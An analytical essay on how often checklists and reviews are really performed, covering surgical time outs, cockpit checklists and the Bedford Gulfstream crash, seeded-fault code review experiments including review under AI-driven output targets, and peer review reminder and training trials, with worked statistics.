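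The teams seem to have chosen which checks to skip, rather than missing them through simple carelessness. They nearly always did the checks that prevent an operation on the wrong patient, and dropped the ones that may have seemed pointless in a routine case. Biffl and colleagues suggest the same explanation, noting that people who work together every day may not need introductions and that a hernia repair may have no critical steps to discuss. They still want teams to go through every item, so that speaking up becomes a habit. Whether or not skipping an item is justified, someone reading a form with every box ticked can't tell that the team chose to skip it.

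Biffl and colleagues cite a British study of 294 operations at five hospitals. Administrative audits showed checklist use in 95% of cases, but observers saw active participation in 73% and heard all the information in only 55%.

The most recent hospital study, by Rennie and colleagues (2026), covered 212 vascular procedures in Belgium. According to Turley and Brindle's commentary, video again showed that teams did less of the time out than they reported. Teams completed fewer items with an electronic checklist than with a paper one, although they communicated about equally well with both. More experienced surgeons were also less likely to complete the checklist. Turley and Brindle attribute this to leadership and how much surgeons believe in the checklist. A surgeon who has done an operation hundreds of times without trouble may also see less reason to stop and talk about it.

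### Completed checklists and deaths

If teams often skip steps, patients whose teams completed every step should do better. A before-and-after study at a Dutch hospital by van Klei and colleagues (2012) seems to confirm this. Bekos and colleagues report its odds ratios for death as 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.70) when the team completed the whole checklist, 1.09 (0.78 to 1.52) when it completed part, and 1.16 (0.86 to 1.56) when it completed none. Taken at face value, these results suggest that completing the checklist more than halved the odds of death and that completing only part of it had no benefit.

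But teams did not complete checklists at random. Biffl and colleagues note that compliance in the Dutch study was poor in urgent operations and with sicker patients, who are more likely to die whatever the team does with the form. Suppose a checklist has no effect at all. Let 90% of operations be planned, with a death rate of 0.5%, and 10% be emergencies, with a death rate of 5%. Overall, 0.95% of patients die. If teams complete the checklist in 45% of planned operations and 5% of emergencies, the death rate with a completed checklist is

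(0.405 × 0.5% + 0.005 × 5%) / 0.41 = 0.55%

and without one it is 1.22%. Compared with the overall rate, the odds ratios are 0.58 and 1.29, although the checklist did nothing. (These figures are invented.)

The Dutch researchers adjusted for differences between patients, which removes part of this effect. But they could adjust only for what the hospital had recorded, and a surgeon can often see trouble that the data don't show. A patient's decline can also be the reason a checklist is incomplete. If someone is bleeding heavily at the end of an operation, the team may rush them to intensive care and skip the sign-out. Teams that finish checklists may also be more careful in general, in which case their patients would have done better even without the checklist.

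Selection cannot explain everything, because sorting patients into groups does not change how many die in total. The Dutch teams fully completed 39% of checklists. If the overall death rate had stayed the same, and the ratio in that group was 0.44, the ratio in the remaining 61% would have to be about

(1 − 0.39 × 0.44) / 0.61 = 1.36

The reported ratios of 1.09 and 1.16 are lower than that. Together the three figures imply that deaths fell by roughly 15% overall, close to the reduction that would fit the results from both Ontario and South Carolina. The estimate is rough, since 1.36 lies inside both confidence intervals, and general improvements in care could have caused the fall. It is still a more believable estimate of the checklist's effect than the 56% reduction in odds among patients with a completed form.

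The Norwegian trial, in which complications fell even without the full checklist, also gives a reason to doubt that only a complete one helps.

### Answering without looking in the cockpit

Airline crews usually confirm checklist steps aloud instead of ticking them off, but a spoken answer can be wrong in the same way as a tick. In their 1993 field study *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener found, among other problems, that some pilots ran several items together, saw a wrongly set switch as correct, or never finished a list after an interruption.

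For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from procedure he could see, however small. He recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight, and 194 of them involved checklists.

In 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, or said it was set correctly when it was not. One captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off. A first officer looked at the card instead of looking up at the switches. In another 17 cases, a pilot ran the checklist from memory. Anyone listening to a recording of these checklists could have thought the crew had done them properly.

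Dismukes and Berman offer explanations other than laziness. A pilot who set a switch a minute ago expects to find it set, and may look straight at it without noticing it is wrong. A pilot may also be remembering an earlier flight. A habit that slows the check down may help more than good intentions. Berman praised a first officer who pointed at each switch while calling it out, which drew both pilots' attention to it.

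The deviations were rare compared with the chances to make them. One airline's checklists had 197 items, and a pilot could get each wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman estimated that the error rate was probably well under 1% per opportunity. The true rate may be higher, because the crews knew that Berman was watching and he could judge where they looked only from the direction of their heads.

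Crews corrected only 18% of all deviations and 14% of those involving checklists. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible effect except to weaken a safeguard slightly. For example, one pilot is supposed to announce when the aircraft has 1,000 feet to go before levelling off. In 137 cases the pilot left out the call or waited for an automatic chime, and the autopilot levelled the aircraft anyway. The call matters only when someone has set the automation wrongly, and pilots may go years without having such a flight.

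### The Bedford crash

On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock engaged, the same mistake that destroyed Boeing's Model 299 in 1935. By 2014, releasing the gust lock was on a checklist. A later checklist included testing the flight controls by moving them through their full range, which would have revealed the lock even if the crew had forgotten to release it.

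The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that they had done neither. Its *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM* reports that the pilots had not done a complete control check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs in the aircraft. Using recorded flight data from 176 takeoffs, including the last, NTSB identified two complete checks and 16 partial ones. It concluded that the omission was intentional and habitual. Both pilots were experienced, and there was no sign that fatigue, drugs or illness had played a part.

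The crew's own experience would have given them little reason to change. Suppose pilots leave the gust lock on once in every thousand flights (an invented figure). A crew that never tests the controls then has a chance of

0.999^175 = 84%

of making 175 takeoffs without the lock ever being on. From the pilots' seats, skipping the check looks safe.

A mechanical safeguard also failed. With the lock on, the throttle levers should have moved no more than 6 degrees, which would have made the problem obvious to the pilots. Tests on other G-IVs showed that the levers could move three to four times that far. The NTSB therefore also faulted Gulfstream for the design and the Federal Aviation Administration for certifying it. The pilots could still have stopped on the pavement if they had acted within about 11 seconds of first saying that the lock was on.

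To find out whether other crews skipped the check, the NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to look at industry-wide recorder data. The NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews did only part of the check on 15.6% of flights and none of it on 2.0%. Incomplete checks were therefore common, although the Bedford pilots were an extreme case.

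The crash had little lasting effect. The share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.8% before it and 1.5% after it, but the earlier average included an unusually bad month, January 2013, when the rate was 6.3%. By the end of 2015 the rate was back to 2.0%. The share of flights with partial checks did not change significantly. In the last three months of 2015, after the NTSB had published its full report, crews skipped all or part of the check on 17.6% of flights, almost exactly the same as before.

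Pilots had just had a vivid reminder of why the check matters, and presumably all of them wanted to survive the flight, so indifference to the result does not easily explain the skipped checks. More likely, many crews did not believe that the check would make any difference that day. The figures may also understate how often crews skip the check across business aviation, because they come from operators that monitored flight data. Only about 1% of operators did so, and those were probably among the more safety-minded.

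### What automatic recorders can and cannot verify

A flight recorder avoids the main weakness of a form because pilots do not write the record themselves, so they cannot save time by entering a control movement they never made. For the same reason, Dismukes and Berman favour electronic checklists that sense whether a switch is in the right position. If the switch is off, saying "On" does not complete the item.

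Even when a step is a physical movement, someone has to decide what counts as doing it. NBAA's team required each control surface to move past a minimum angle in both directions, allowing for sensor accuracy and each aircraft's setup. If a pilot stopped just short of that angle, the team did not count the check of that surface as valid. Some of the 15.6% may therefore be crews who did nearly all of the check, which is much less worrying than leaving out the rudder.

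The recorder also shows only that the controls moved, not that the pilot paid attention to how they moved. This matters little for a jammed control, since a pilot can hardly push against a lock without noticing. It matters more for a gauge, because the recorder can store the reading but not whether anyone looked at it.

Sound recordings have a different limitation because they can miss steps done silently. At Bedford, the cockpit voice recorder picked up no checklist before takeoff, but the NTSB could not rule out that one of the pilots had completed some of the lists silently. The flight data proved that the pilots had not tested the controls. The Copenhagen researchers had the same difficulty with silent checks of the oximeter, and no recording shows how hard a surgeon thought before speaking.

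A recording also doesn't show why someone skipped a step. NBAA's data were anonymous, which encouraged operators to share them, but as the magazine Flying pointed out, it also meant that nobody could ask the crews for their reasons. The reason matters because a crew that forgot the check may need a better reminder, while one that thinks the check is useless needs persuading or supervising.

Recordings also change nothing until someone looks at them. The memory card in the Bedford aircraft held data from nine months of takeoffs, nearly all made without a complete control check, but NTSB investigators examined the data only after the crash.

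## Instructions, checklists and required coverage in code review

Code-review software records who approved a change and when, but not how closely they read it. Organisations have tried to influence the reading by telling reviewers what to look for, giving them questions to answer, or making sure someone looks at every change. Testing whether such rules work with seeded errors takes fairly few resources.

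### From inspection meetings to online approval

In the inspections Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976, reviewers had time to prepare and then met with the author to discuss the code. They also had a checklist to ensure a basic standard. Small teams that held inspections had fewer errors left to find in testing, according to *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014).

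Most reviewers now read changes at their own screens, whenever they have time. McIntosh and colleagues describe how this works in Gerrit, a popular review tool. Reviewers leave comments and give the change a positive or negative score, whose size reflects their confidence. The team decides which scores a change needs, for instance one positive score from a reviewer and one from a tester, which may be a program. Gerrit then merges the change automatically once it has them. Approval takes one click. An inspection was presumably harder to fake, because even an unprepared reviewer had to sit with the author and talk about the code.

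*On the effects of program slicing for vulnerability detection during code inspection* summarises a survey of 153 articles from 1980 to 2008, which concluded that the real problem with inspections was weak implementation in the software industry. Supporters of the surgical checklist made a similar argument about its use in Ontario.

### Reading with and without a checklist

Researchers distinguish two common ways of reading code for faults. In ad hoc reading, reviewers get no directions, so the result depends on their skill and experience. In checklist-based reading, they answer a list of questions about the code. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, point out several weaknesses of such lists. A question like "Is the inspected artifact correct?" gives reviewers no method for answering it. Many lists lack instructions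 on whether to go through the code once per question or read it all before answering. Like the checklists in surgery and aviation, they also tend to cover only the kinds of fault that have come up before.

Akinola and Osofisan compared the two methods with 20 final-year computer science students in Nigeria. Ten read ad hoc and ten used a checklist, and all of them looked for 18 planted errors in 156 lines of Java. The paper reports no significant difference, but the students' individual scores suggest that the checklist group did worse. On average they found 33% of the errors, while the ad hoc group found 46%. The researchers had combined each group into four teams of one to four students, which may have left too few results to compare. With the standard deviations of the individual scores (9.0 and 8.3 percentage points), an ordinary t-test gives

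t = (45.6 − 33.3) / √((9.0² + 8.3²) / 10) = 3.2

A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The checklist group also stopped sooner, after an average of 42 minutes compared with 59 for the other group. Both groups found about one error every seven minutes. The list may have given the students a point at which they felt finished, without making them read any worse. Someone reading without a list has to decide when to stop, and a conscientious person will probably keep reading for longer. This is only a guess, because there were so few students and all were new to inspection.

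Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) mentions one study in which undergraduates with a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms, and another in which a checklist helped guide students through a review. Two other studies, one of them by Porter and colleagues, found no significant difference. Their reviewers inspected software requirements (descriptions of what a program should do), so those results may not apply to code.

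Some procedures also tell reviewers how to read the code. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) gave developers three review tasks. Some reviewed ad hoc, some used a checklist, and some used a guided checklist that set out a review strategy. Wurzel Gonçalves told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that the guided checklist did not make reviewers more efficient on complex changes, because it limited their individual approach. They did better with a simple checklist and the freedom to read the code in their own way. The participants had little experience of code review, so they might have been expected to benefit most from detailed directions.

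Experienced reviewers don't seem to follow a fixed route either. For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), researchers watched reviewers whom others had recommended as especially good, and found that they worked opportunistically, adapting their approach to each change. That is a reason to be careful about imposing a strict sequence on them, although it does not prove that improvising makes them good.

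### Two planted security faults

Braz and colleagues tested the much simpler step of telling reviewers what kind of fault to look for. Their 150 online participants, most of them software engineers, reviewed 160 lines of Java that let users register for a website. The code contained two security faults. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if the database reported an error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly.

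The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions:

- **No instruction.** Participants reviewed the code without being told what to look for.
- **Security instruction.** The researchers said that they were interested in security issues and explained what a software vulnerability is.
- **General checklist.** Participants got the same instruction and 22 security questions, some of which did not apply to this code.
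- **Tailored checklist.** Participants got the same instruction and only the seven questions that did apply.

| Condition | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| General checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

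The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 out of 41 is 68%. The count of 28 is right, since the four groups have to add up to the 80 people who found the MD5 fault.

Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, which overstates a large effect. Each reviewer had two faults to find. The uninstructed reviewers found 8 out of a possible 66, or 12%, and the other three groups together found 127 out of 234, or 54%. That is about 4.5 times as many. The figure of eight is an odds ratio, which compares faults found per fault missed:

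(127 / 107) / (8 / 58) = 8.6

An odds ratio approximates the ratio of the probabilities only when both probabilities are small, and 54% is not small. The average also combines very different results for the two faults. The instructed groups were about three times as likely to find the MD5 fault and 15 times as likely to find the logged password, although the second figure depends on the single uninstructed reviewer who found the password.

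Neither checklist added a significant gain. This is surprising, because the general list had two questions directly about the planted faults, and the software warned reviewers who left questions unanswered. Even with the tailored list, more than half of the reviewers missed the password and about a third missed MD5. Some reviewers said they had read the list only after the review or had ignored it. One thought MD5 was a good choice, so a question about it could not help much. The list did work as a reminder for others. One reviewer went back to the logging code after reading the question about it and saw the problem.

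The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from the checklists. With 41 reviewers in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 61% to about 87%, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Most of the gain probably came from the instruction, and a checklist may have added a little.

### What the instruction changed

The instruction may have made reviewers care more, pay attention to different things, or see their job differently. The paper attributes the effect to "mental attitude", a term that could cover all three.

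Little evidence suggests that the instructed reviewers simply worked harder. Every condition offered the same reward, a five-dollar donation to charity. If the instruction had worked by making people spend longer on the review, adjusting for time should have removed much of its effect. But the instruction multiplied the odds of finding the MD5 fault by 5.8 in the raw figures, and still by about 5.1 after Braz and colleagues adjusted for time, experience and other differences. People can try harder without taking longer, though, so this does not rule out an increase in motivation.

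The reviewers' own explanations point more towards attention. Among uninstructed reviewers who missed the logged password, nine said they had been concentrating on something other than security, six said they had overlooked the code, and four said they lacked the knowledge. Among those who missed it after getting only the instruction, the numbers were one, six and four. People are not always right about why they missed something, but this is what one would expect if the instruction redirected their attention without making them more observant or better informed.

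Three uninstructed participants also said that finding the MD5 fault was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed that there would be a separate security assessment. Another had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". That reviewer may have been very conscientious. When a careful person misunderstands the task, an instruction can correct the mistake, but more care cannot.

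Reviewers still differed after receiving the instruction. Among the 117 who got it, those who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to find the logged password. The odds of finding it were about 2.3 times as high with each step up the answer scale. The researchers found no clear link for MD5, and they tested many reviewer characteristics, so one positive result is weak evidence.

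The effect may not be as large in a workplace. A participant who hears that the researchers are interested in security has good reason to suspect a security fault. An employee who sees the same reminder on every change, most of which are harmless, may soon stop noticing it. The experiment also had no planted faults of other kinds, so it could not show whether looking for security problems made people miss ordinary bugs. If it does, a company that tells reviewers to focus on security, then speed, then readability may catch about as many faults overall as it did before.

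### Reviewing every change

In Braz and colleagues' experiment, participants had to scroll past all the code before they could finish. Coverage was complete in that sense, yet 32 of the 33 uninstructed reviewers missed the logged password.

McIntosh and colleagues looked for the effect of coverage in three large open-source projects: Qt, which programmers use to build applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They calculated what share of the changes to each component (a folder of code) had gone through review, and then counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. Their counts make it possible to compare components in which every change had a review with the rest:

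| Release | Every change reviewed: components with later defects | Other components with later defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Only Qt 5.1.0 shows a large difference in favour of full coverage. In ITK, the fully reviewed components were more likely to have defects. Developers may have been changing those components more, which creates both reviews and bugs. The reviews themselves presumably did not cause the defects.

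McIntosh and colleagues therefore adjusted for size, earlier defects, the number of occasional contributors and other influences. After this adjustment, higher coverage was associated with significantly fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but not in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK. When they compared fully reviewed components with the rest, as in the table, the difference was significant only in Qt 5.1.0. The two methods gave the same result only for ITK, where neither showed a significant benefit, so it is hard to have much confidence in either set of results.

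Next they asked whether it mattered how much reviewers took part. They kept only the components with full coverage, leaving out VTK because it had too few, and measured three signs of a superficial review: the author was the only person to approve the change, nobody commented, or approval came faster than a reviewer could read at 200 lines an hour. Components with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three remaining releases. Each of the other two signs was significant in one release. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five more defects in a typical component if authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the study, also linked reviewers' expertise to software quality.

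These results, which suggest that a required review does little good unless the reviewer engages with the code, have not held up well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalysed the same Qt data and repeated the study on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which other variables were in the model. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. Earlier defects, size and authorship were the best predictors. When the researchers discussed this with McIntosh, he agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

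Krutauz and colleagues also offer a reason why undiscussed changes are linked to defects. These changes tended to be in files with a history of defects, and such files go on having them. A manager who responded by requiring a comment on every change might get a lot of comments saying "looks fine" and the same number of bugs. Reviewers may still find many faults before release, but comparing components within projects that review nearly everything is a poor way to detect that.

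### The order of files

A reviewer who opens every file still does not read them all equally well. Most review tools list files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) analysed 219,476 proposed changes to Java projects on GitHub and found that files further down the list got fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of lines changed and whether a file contained tests.

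Comments are only a rough sign of attention, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which 106 people, mostly developers, reviewed five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers randomly decided which bug came first. One bug was in a discount rule that should have covered membership levels 2 to 4 but left out level 2. When that file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other bug was a missing command that made the program double the cost of shipping to Britain. Reviewers found it 52% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

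The paper reports the first result as 64% lower odds of finding the bug. Later papers have said that reviewers were 64% less likely to find it, but their chance of finding it fell by about 41%. Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters said a bug's position had not affected whether they found it. If people don't notice their attention fading, wanting to be thorough will not be enough to correct it.

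A simple rule could spread the attention more evenly. Suppose two reviewers work independently and have the detection rates from the discount bug. If both start at the top, at least one of them finds a bug in the first file 85% of the time and a bug in the last file 59% of the time. If one starts at the bottom, the chance is

1 − (0.39 × 0.64) = 75%

for either file. Neither reviewer has to be more careful than before, and the average rises only slightly, from 72% to 75%, but no file is always at the end.

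An experiment that Davila and Nunes describe suggests that reading order can sometimes help. Reviewers who read the tests before the main code found more faults in the tests and the same share of faults in the main code. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports a controlled experiment in which splitting a large change into smaller, self-contained ones did not help reviewers find more defects or better understand the purpose of the change.

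It is less certain that file order has much effect on the bugs that reach users. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 proposed changes in 182 projects and counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next proposed change to it included a bug fix. The share of files with a hidden bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. This relationship is very weak, and alphabetical order sorts files by folder and name, so later files may be of a different kind. The measure is also loose, since more than half of all files met it.

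Their figures on comments are more useful. Each additional file in a change cut a given file's odds of getting a comment by 8.7%, so eight more files would roughly halve those odds. Files that later needed a fix had received slightly more comments than the others. Reviewers may have sensed which files were risky without finding what was wrong with them.

Developers worry more about file order in general than Fregnan and colleagues' participants did about its effect on their own reviews. For *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), the same three researchers surveyed 1,355 developers. Only 10% thought alphabetical order was best, and 64% were concerned it might make them miss bugs.

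### Review under a target to double output

Reviewers in experiments can usually take as long as they like. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of accepted changes per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

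The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of developers had also grown, so the company had 3.1 times as many changes to review. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The fall in human review looks more serious in absolute terms, because the number of changes also rose, to 310 for every 100 before. About 11 of the original 100 got no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, which is nine times as many.

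The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments. The share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number he or she approved without comment doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. But the steady number of changes with comments suggests that reviewers had limited time or energy for detailed review, and that they handled most of the extra changes by just clicking approve.

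Reviewers may have cared as much as before, but they had twice as many changes to review, and the company's target counted accepted changes, which a slow review could only delay. Requiring a human to approve every change would have raised coverage to 100%, but unless reviewers also got more time, it would probably have led to more silent approvals.

Other evidence suggests that this company is not unusual. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that the volume, size and poor quality of AI-assisted changes could tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. One company, StrongDM, told its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

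The pattern in open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that about 80% of changes without signs of AI use had a formal human review, and that this share hardly changed after AI agents arrived. The rate for AI-written changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For a group with heavy signs of automation, which the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before they could have used AI agents, so AI explains at most part of the difference between them and everyone else.

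The thinner reviews at He and colleagues' company did not obviously lower quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop, but note that their measures miss many defects and outages, as well as any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

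The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews may not have been preventing many reversals. The second explanation would fit Krutauz and colleagues' results. The company introduced AI writing and AI review over the same period, so its records cannot separate the two. It could separate them with a seeded-error test, planting the same faults in changes reviewed by AI alone, by hurried people alone, and by both.

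## Reminders and assigned checkers in peer review

Medical journals have planted errors in papers to test their reviewers, and they have run randomised trials of ways to improve reviews. In some trials the journals reminded reviewers what to check, and in others they assigned one extra person to check it.

### How many planted errors reviewers report

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers at the British Medical Journal (BMJ). They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, says reviewers reported only about one in five of the minor errors.

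If reviewers missed errors independently, two reviewers would together report about half of the major errors, and three about two-thirds, but some errors were harder to spot. Reviewers reported biased randomisation (an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments) most often, and were particularly poor at noticing errors about the study's context.

Reviewers also differed a good deal from one another. If they had all had the same 29% chance of reporting each error in the first paper, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 1.4 errors. Houghton gives it as 1.9. If v is the standard deviation of reviewers' personal detection rates, then

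1.9² = 9 × 0.29 × 0.71 + 9 × 8 × v²

so v is about 0.16. A fairly good reviewer would report 45% of the errors and a fairly poor one 13%. Some of this may reflect lasting differences between people. In an analysis of 2,220 reviews in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), the reviewer's identity explained 41% of the variation in rated quality that remained after allowing for the manuscript and the editor.

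Some reviewers may also have noticed more than they reported. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, described an earlier test in which the journal sent 300 reviewers a paper with eight inserted errors, and nobody spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who had been one of the 300, wrote to Times Higher Education to dispute his conclusions. She had told the BMJ that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked. She would have scored three at most on a count of reported errors.

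Stopping there was reasonable. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, advise reviewers who find a truly fatal flaw to describe it, say that they did not review the rest, and stop.

But early stopping cannot explain most of the missed errors. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop, yet they reported fewer errors than those who recommended it. Fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomisation, which made the comparison of treatments unfair, while more than 60% of those who recommended rejection did. This evidence is partly circular, since spotting that error is a good reason to recommend rejection, but most reviewers who did not recommend rejection still failed to report it.

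### Training reviewers

Reviewers may miss errors because they don't know what to look for, and a journal can try to teach them. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined five comparisons of training with usual practice, covering 616 reviewers, and found that training had no overall effect on the quality of reviews. Reviewers attended workshops, worked through a package on their own, discussed their reports with a senior colleague, or saw how editors had rated their reports.

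That average may hide differences between courses, as some kinds of training may have helped while others did nothing or made reviews worse. Bruce and colleagues estimated that 66% of the variation between results was beyond what chance would explain (heterogeneity). Many reviewers also dropped out, and one trial that began with 150 had usable results for only 22. The trials judged quality by rating scales, mostly editors' own, which may not reflect how many errors a reviewer finds.

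The BMJ trial did count errors. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes how reviewers attended a workshop, received a self-taught package or got no training. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of the nine errors (36%) and untrained reviewers found 2.7 (30%). Cochrane has little confidence in this difference.

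Accounts of how long the benefit lasted are not quite consistent. According to ReimagineReview, an online registry of peer-review experiments, the benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training. But Cochrane's figures seem to come from the last of the three papers. Two trained groups averaging 3.25 and an untrained group of the same size averaging 2.7 would average 3.07 overall, close to the result for the third paper and well above the 2.71 for the second. A small benefit may therefore have lasted.

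Trained reviewers spent 117 minutes on a review and untrained ones 109, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So if training helped, it was probably by improving what reviewers knew or looked for, without making them work much longer. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests that longer, more structured programmes might have a lasting effect where short courses have not.

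### Ten items in an email

Checking whether a paper contains certain information should be easier than judging its methods. For randomised trials, most medical journals use a guideline called CONSORT, which lists what a report should include, such as how the researchers produced the random sequence, who was blinded (did not know which treatment each patient received) and how many patients dropped out. The reviewer knows in advance what to look for, as a surgical team does with a checklist.

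Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested a reminder at seven medical journals. When the first reviewer agreed to review a trial report, the researchers randomly assigned the manuscript to usual practice or to the reminder. The editorial office sent reviewers in the reminder group an extra email describing the ten most important and poorly reported CONSORT items, and asked them to check for these items and request anything missing.

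The journals published 243 of the papers. Assessors who did not know which group each paper was in judged that papers in the reminder group adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items, compared with 66.6% in the other group. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0), so the reminder probably improved less than one item in ten.

A second trial did the same with 178 trial protocols, the plans that researchers publish before they have results. The share of items adequately reported was 46.1% with the reminder and 45.6% without it, which left plenty of room for improvement. The authors and reviewers had not been told about the experiment, which avoids a problem in many of the surgical studies.

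Speich and colleagues offer several explanations. Unpaid reviewers may have been unwilling to take on another task, or may have known no more about reporting guidelines than the authors did. Some may not have noticed the email. Others may have asked for missing information that the authors did not supply, in which case the reminder worked on the reviewers but did not improve the papers' reporting.

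How the journals delivered the reminder may matter too. During a surgical time out, the team is in the same room and someone is waiting for an answer. The journals asked reviewers by email to check ten items, but an editor could not easily tell a reviewer who had ignored the email from one who had checked everything and found nothing missing.

Giving reviewers the information they need to spot a discrepancy may not be enough either. Speich and colleagues cite a trial by Jones and colleagues in which reviewers received the main outcome that each study's researchers had registered beforehand, and needed only to compare it with the one in the manuscript. This did not make published papers more likely to match the register.

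### One person with the job

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested a more demanding procedure at BMJ Open, a large general medical journal. They randomly assigned 24 trial reports to usual review or to usual review plus a check by David Blanco, the lead investigator. He was a PhD student with a background in statistics who had spent two years studying how to get authors to follow reporting guidelines.

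Blanco checked eight CONSORT items and wrote a report for the authors with precise requests and examples of good wording. If a paper described its trial only as "double-blind", for instance, he might ask exactly who had been blinded. The editor sent his report to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

The journal required authors to submit a completed CONSORT checklist, and all 24 papers had one. Yet the assessors found that, before review, the papers adequately reported an average of only 4.6 of the eight items. The authors may have filled in the checklist in good faith, because someone who has written "double-blind" may well think that this satisfies the blinding item. As with the surgical records, a completed form was poor evidence that the work it recorded was complete.

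After the first round of review, papers that Blanco had checked scored an average of 7.01 out of eight, compared with 5.68 for the others. Adjusted for their scores before review, the difference was 1.43 items (0.31 to 2.58). The table shows this in percentages so that it can be compared with the reminder trials.

| Trial | Check added to usual review | Items adequate with it | Items adequate without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
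|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | Email to ordinary reviewers | 69% | 67% | 3 points (−3 to 8) |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Email to ordinary reviewers | 46% | 46% | 1 point (−5 to 6) |
| Blanco and colleagues, trial reports | One expert | 88% | 71% | 18 points, adjusted (4 to 32) |

The expert's effect looks about six times as large as the reminder's in trial reports, but with only 24 papers it is very uncertain. Using the standard errors implied by the two intervals, the gap between the effects is

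15 ± 1.96 × √(7.2² + 2.7²) = 15 ± 15 percentage points

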